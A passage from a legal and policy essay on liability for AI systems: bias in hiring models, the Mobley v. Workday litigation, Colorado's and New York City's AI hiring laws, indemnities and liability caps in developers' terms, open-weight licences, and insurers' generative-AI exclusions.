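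Neither experiment suggests that closed models are fairer than open ones. Both found a bias in favour of women, whereas the tool in the hiring case ranked women low. If the employer had used one of these models, the low rankings would more likely have come from fine-tuning or from the employer's own rules. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found the opposite bias in three open-weight models of another type, which measure how closely a CV matches a job description. These models favoured names associated with women in only 11% of tests, and names associated with white people in 85%. Developers have replaced most of the models in all three experiments, so an employer would have to test its own tool.

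Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from the open models. They found patterns in each model's internal activations that tracked race and sex, and neutralised those patterns while the model ran. The remaining differences were usually under one percentage point and always under 2.5. Anyone running a downloaded model can make this change, but a customer of a closed model has to ask the developer to make it.

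### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, which makes his case the main US test of whether a supplier of hiring software is itself liable for discrimination.

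Workday argued that it was a software vendor not covered by the federal discrimination statutes. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin held that a company can be an agent if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin compared Workday to a pensions administrator that a court had held liable for calculations that favoured men, without asking whether a person or a machine did them.

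Judge Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. The judge dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue.

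In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley in a collective claim, a step with a low bar, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current workforces, which could reproduce existing biases, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies the allegation.

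On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants described the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, applicants' experiences alone cannot show that the AI caused their rejections, but the comparison does not test whether the scores were biased. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software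 discriminates.

The applicants have had difficulty getting the evidence they need. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a May 2026 ruling that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the data were confidential, even though Workday had publicly mentioned doing such testing. PYMNTS reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, although some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that customers own their content under Workday's contract, and the court found that Workday had no right to obtain the records on demand.

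Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so the results stay confidential. This is sensible for a defendant, but it lets a company advertise its testing while withholding the results from the people it may have harmed.

Under Judge Lin's reasoning, a company's role in hiring matters more than whether the model's weights are public. The reasoning would rarely apply to a developer that only publishes weights, because an employer that downloads a general model and builds its own tool has not delegated any hiring to the developer. The developer of a closed general model is in a somewhat weaker position, since its computers produce the rankings, but it could still argue that it sold access to a model and never agreed to screen applicants. A vendor that builds a screening service on either kind of model looks much more like Workday.

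The same pattern appears in housing. Landlords relied on scores from SafeRent Solutions, a specialist supplier, to make decisions about prospective tenants. In 2024, the company agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers.

### The federal government steps back

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley's theory in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations based solely on disparate impact. An Amazon driver sued the agency after it closed the investigation in her case. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that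 a judge dismissed her lawsuit in November 2025 because she had no right to challenge the agency's enforcement choices, and suggested that she sue Amazon directly.

The order did not change the statutes, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. But the retreat matters especially for algorithmic bias, because an agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has proved anything, while a rejected applicant must first find a lawyer and bring a plausible claim. The applicant in the hiring case may not know that other women had the same experience.

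State law has become more important as a result. In June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under the state's employment discrimination law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not. The ruling could also help applicants in other states, since the claims depend on where Workday acted.

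### Colorado's law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law. Davis Polk explains that this law drops the duty of reasonable care, along with mandatory risk programmes and impact assessments. The new law mostly requires companies to give information to people affected by automated decisions.

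Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer to tell applicants if a tool will materially influence the hiring decision. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, correct wrong personal data, and request a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision. The employer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

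Developers and deployers must keep records for three years, which helps applicants who don't suspect discrimination until long after the decision. However, they only have to keep what is needed to show they complied with this law, which may not include every applicant's scores. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises the law for not letting individuals sue over violations, although an applicant can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law.

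When she does, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. If it found the developer 40% responsible for $100,000 in damages, the developer would normally owe $40,000. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one company's discrimination to the other.

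These rules do not cover most developers of general models when their models are used in hiring. A company that makes a component does not count as a developer if someone builds it into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. Open-weight developers can easily meet this condition, and it gives closed developers some reason not to ask what their customers are building. Anyone who deliberately turns a general model into a hiring product and offers it to employers becomes the developer. An employer that builds a tool only for itself is just a deployer.

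The attorney general's draft rules would also extend duties to "midstream developers" (Byte Back, 2026), meaning companies that build someone else's tool into their own product. The rules were not final in late October. The attorney general promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that such a promise does not bind later enforcement decisions. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI might delay the law. As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

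### New York City's mandatory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

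The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the hiring case could publish the audit's ratio of 0.67 for women and keep using the tool without breaking this law. However, the audit would give rejected women useful evidence for a discrimination suit. The law does not require audits for age or disability bias, so one would not have covered two of Mobley's three original claims.

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer that claims its recruiters make the decisions can skip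 the audit, and outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers also have an incentive not to publish their results. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, which could add up, but only if the city finds the violation. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could lead to a much more expensive class action. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about. The city received two complaints in the law's first two years.

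A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller suggests that the city also missed violations. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask how to complain about a hiring tool, staff misdirected 75% of the calls.

New York's experience is a poor test of whether bias audits reduce discrimination, because so few employers seem to have done them. But it does show what a mandatory audit needs. A city could require every employer that uses a ranking tool to register it, including those that say a person makes the final decision, and could inspect some of them without waiting for complaints. It could also collect the audit results itself, so that employers couldn't avoid scrutiny by not publishing them.

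The law applies equally to tools built on open and closed models, but the work of complying may differ. A vendor can commission one audit that covers many customers if the customers contribute their own data. An employer that builds a tool from downloaded weights has to arrange its own audit. In the EU, such an employer's duties to manage bias risks do not start until December 2027.

### What downloaded weights would let an applicant prove

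Suppose a woman rejected for a job learns that the employer built its hiring tool on a particular open-weight model. She might learn this from the explanation that Colorado's law entitles her to request. Her expert could download the model, write 1,000 applications in two versions that differ only in the applicant's sex, and ask the model which applicant in each pair to interview. If it chose the man in 560 pairs and the woman in 440, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 tries.

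This result would help show that her suspicion is plausible, which may be enough to prevent an early dismissal and make the employer disclose its records. It would not prove that the employer's tool discriminated, because the test would leave out any fine-tuning and the employer's instructions. Karvonen and Marks found that even a few details about the employer can bring out a bias.

She would also need to know how many men and women applied, their qualifications and whom the tool selected. The weights contain none of this, and even the employer's records may be incomplete. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

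If the model were closed, the expert could run the same 1,000 pairs through an ordinary account, unless the developer had replaced the model or its terms forbade the test. Weights are more useful once a court has ordered the employer to hand over its applications, instructions and fine-tuned copy. The expert could then rerun the actual decisions on the same version of the tool, remove the rule on career breaks, neutralise the internal values that track sex, and count how many more women the tool would have selected. If the selected candidates were equally qualified, the plaintiff would have strong evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed. She would still have to show that the employer had refused to adopt it, so it would help if someone had proposed the change before the lawsuit.

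## Licences, contracts and insurance: who finally pays

Colorado's ban on using contracts to shift the cost of discrimination is unusual. In most disputes over an AI model, a court can order one company to pay the injured person, and that company can then try to recover the money from another company or an insurer. Suppose the patient in the dosage case wins $500,000. Contracts the patient has never seen may determine which company or insurer bears the loss.

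The contract terms that matter most are indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else has to pay a third party. A liability cap limits how much one party to the contract can recover from the other.

### What closed developers promise

Developers of closed models indemnify their business customers, but mainly against intellectual property claims. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company defends a paying customer if someone alleges that the model's training data or outputs infringe a copyright or similar right. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a similar promise about outputs, but neither promise covers a patient's injury. OpenAI's promise also has six exceptions, including one for customers who switched off its safety features.

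Anthropic and OpenAI both make the customer responsible for accuracy. Anthropic's customers must judge whether outputs suit their purpose and must tell their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A health app can hardly display that notice prominently without undermining its product, but omitting it would breach the contract. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must verify the information and exercise their own professional judgement.

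Anthropic provides its service "as is" and caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap also applies to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. An app company that had paid $60,000 in fees could recover at most that amount of a $500,000 loss, and only if it showed that Anthropic was liable. It would have to do so in arbitration, which is usually private, so the public might never learn which company introduced the error.

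Customers also give indemnities, which the cap does not limit. Anthropic's customers must cover it for claims related to inputs from them or their users. The patient's question was an input, so on a literal reading the app company might have to pay even if the patient sued only Anthropic. An arbitrator might read the clause more narrowly, as covering data the customer had no right to submit. OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 was broader and made customers cover any claim related to their applications. OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 2026, which contains a 12-month cap and an intellectual property indemnity, according to the tracking service ConductAtlas. US courts often refuse to apply a general indemnity to the indemnified party's own carelessness unless the wording is clear, so a developer that had ignored a known dosing fault might still bear the loss.

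Some customers get better terms. In a version of its terms for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and removed the cap on its liability for injuries and deaths caused by its own negligence. Federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities, which partly explains the first change. The second suggests that OpenAI can accept uncapped liability for negligent injuries when it wants the business. A start-up that accepts the standard terms online is unlikely to be offered the same changes.

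### Open weights and nobody to recover from

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that supplies the work "as is" and excludes most liability for damage. An app company that accepted this licence would be unlikely to recover the $500,000 from the developer. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that companies running their own copies may have no indemnity for infringing, harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. The app company could claim against the modifier if it had paid for the fine-tuning under a contract that promised a certain quality. If it had only downloaded the modified copy, it would probably have accepted another disclaimer.

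| Who pays the patient $500,000 | Closed version | Open version under an "as is" licence |
|---|---|---|
| The app company | It can recover at most $60,000 from the developer | It probably recovers nothing from the developer |
| The developer | It may recover the full amount from the app company if an indemnity applies | It bears the loss unless a court makes the other companies contribute |

Paying for a closed model therefore gives the app company much less protection against claims over a wrong dose than it might expect. The company could even be worse off than with a model licensed under Apache 2.0, which does not require an indemnity, because it may have promised the closed model's developer an uncapped one. Some open licences do require an indemnity, including Meta's Llama licences, under which users must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

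These terms do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them. But the patient did accept the app's own terms of use. EU product liability law stops the app company from relying on such terms to avoid paying for the injury, while US courts look at the circumstances. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a hospital patient's waiver of the right to sue for negligence. The court stressed that patients need treatment and cannot negotiate. The app company could argue that its user, unlike a hospital patient, was free to ask a pharmacist instead.

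### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers publish their weights but restrict what people may do with them. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes the forbidden uses listed in the Llama 3.2 licence and suggests that BadLlama, a Llama model stripped of its safeguards, plausibly violates Meta's licence. Meta also forbids unlicensed practice of medicine, which might rule out the health app.

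Normally only the developer can enforce a restriction in a model's licence. A US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. It is unclear whether this helps developers of open-weight models, because US copyright requires human authorship and an algorithm sets the weights. A developer without copyright would have to rely on contract law, which might not bind someone who got the file from a friend and never accepted the licence.

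No developer appears to have enforced a use restriction in a reported lawsuit against someone who misused its open-weight model. In 2023 Meta used a copyright notice to get GitHub to remove a tool for downloading leaked Llama weights, but that notice concerned access to a model Meta had not yet published, not how anyone used it. Suing over misuse is expensive, the culprit may be anonymous, and the developer gains little by winning.

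The patient cannot enforce the licence either, but could use it as evidence that the app company ignored a warning. The developer would also cite the restriction to show that it never approved of medical use. That argument would be weak if the developer did nothing despite knowing that many people were ignoring the restriction.

### What hosts promise and remove

An app company can pay a cloud service to run an open model. Cooley notes that such hosts may offer contractual protections, technical support and established security controls. A promise that the service will be secure does not guarantee that the doses the model gives will be right. The only foundation models named in Google Cloud's list of services with extra indemnities are Google's own. Older Google terms, reproduced in the Japanese post *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, disclaimed all liability for customers' use of other developers'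 models.

Sites that host models for download have removed some of them for being offensive or dangerous. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Payment companies could pressure Civitai because it needed them to collect money, but they can't do the same to someone who shares files for free.

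A medical model that sometimes gets doses wrong would attract much less attention. The host would probably leave it up unless someone complained, and would need some expertise to judge the complaint. The host could more easily attach a warning to the model's page and notify the accounts that had downloaded it, as a carmaker does in a recall.

### Insurers exclude AI

Liability insurance could protect the patient as well as the app company, since an insurer may be able to pay when the company cannot. Ordinary business policies used to cover some AI risks without mentioning them. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, explains that insurers are now narrowing this cover. They find AI systems opaque and losses hard to model, and they fear large-scale harm.

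The concern that one fault could cause many claims at once is reasonable. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 health apps, each with a 1% chance of a $500,000 claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 of them, costing $50 million, and will almost never face more than 150. Now suppose all the apps run the same model, which has a 1% chance of a fault that injures one patient in every app. The average cost is the same, but the insurer could owe $5 billion in one year. The danger is greater with an open-weight model because its developer cannot correct every copy at once.

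In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The others remove only part of this cover or apply to separate product policies. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition of generative AI, which includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The app company's general liability policy will not pay for the overdose if it contains the broadest exclusion.

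The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to any use of AI by anyone, in policies covering company directors and professional errors. Fenwick finds similar wording in policies for employment claims, so the employer in the hiring case could lose its cover too. Even without such an exclusion, cover may depend on how the claimant's lawyers describe the case. An employment policy may cover a claim of discrimination but not one about defective software, even though the same tool is at fault.

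It is hard to tell how many companies have lost cover. In July, a Verisk executive who had helped write the ISO exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. By September they were on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that month that most insurers' policies did not mention AI. US courts generally interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour, so the app company might be covered, though it might have to sue its insurer to find out.

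New products are filling part of the gap. Testudo, a specialist in AI insurance, designed a policy that covers injuries to people who rely on AI outputs. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reported before the launch that Testudo would insure businesses that adopt another company's AI system, but not yet developers or vendors that customise or modify models. The modifier in the open dosage case would therefore not qualify, and the app company might not either if the insurer considered its app a customised model. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most businesses have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so it would benefit if more businesses bought them.

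### What insurers ask to see

Some people hope that insurers will do the work of auditors. Neely (2026), a consultant, describes in *AIUC $40m* a start-up that has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed security and reliability standard for AI agents. Neely concludes that "the premium becomes the audit". This is true only if the insurer checks how careful each customer is and charges accordingly. Testudo promised not to conduct invasive audits, which makes its policy easier to buy, but Testudo may be less able to tell a well-tested app from a poorly tested one as a result.

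An insurer considering the health app would have good reason to ask for its dosing tests, filter settings and complaint record, and could also run its own tests. The results would stay relevant for longer with the open-weight version, because the app company can agree to run the same model file for the whole year.

### When nobody can pay

Insurance and indemnities are no help if the party at fault has neither insurance nor money. Whoever modified the model may be a hobbyist, and the start-up that built the health app may be insolvent by the time the patient wins the case. A foreign developer may be able to pay but have no assets in the patient's country, and courts in its own country may refuse to enforce the judgment.

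Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. That works for cars because the authorities register them and the police can check whether a driver is insured, but nobody registers copies of a model's weights. A law that required insurance before anyone could upload a model would deter many volunteers, and others would upload anonymously. Governments could more practically require insurance from companies that offer AI for risky purposes such as medicine, since these companies have to be visible to find customers. This would protect patients whether the company used an open-weight or a closed model, and whether or not anyone could reach the model's developer.

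Compulsory insurance only works if insurers are willing to sell it. If they all excluded injuries caused by generative AI, the requirement would amount to a ban on health apps that use it. In the US nuclear industry, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A few large AI developers could share losses in the same way, but a foreign developer that only publishes weights could easily stay out.

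A compensation fund could cover the remaining cases. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on insurers that other drivers ultimately pay for. A similar fund for health apps would make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones. If 2,000 health app companies each paid $10,000 a year for insurance, a 5% levy would raise $1 million a year, enough to compensate two patients with injuries as serious as the one in the dosage case.

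The Bureau can also try to recover its payments from the uninsured driver. If an AI fund had the same right, it could pay the patient promptly, then sue the app company, the modifier or the developer and demand their records. The fund would have more money and expertise for the lawsuit than a patient would, and it would handle enough cases to notice if the same model kept causing injuries. It could also publish what it learned, so the patient would get an explanation as well as a payment.
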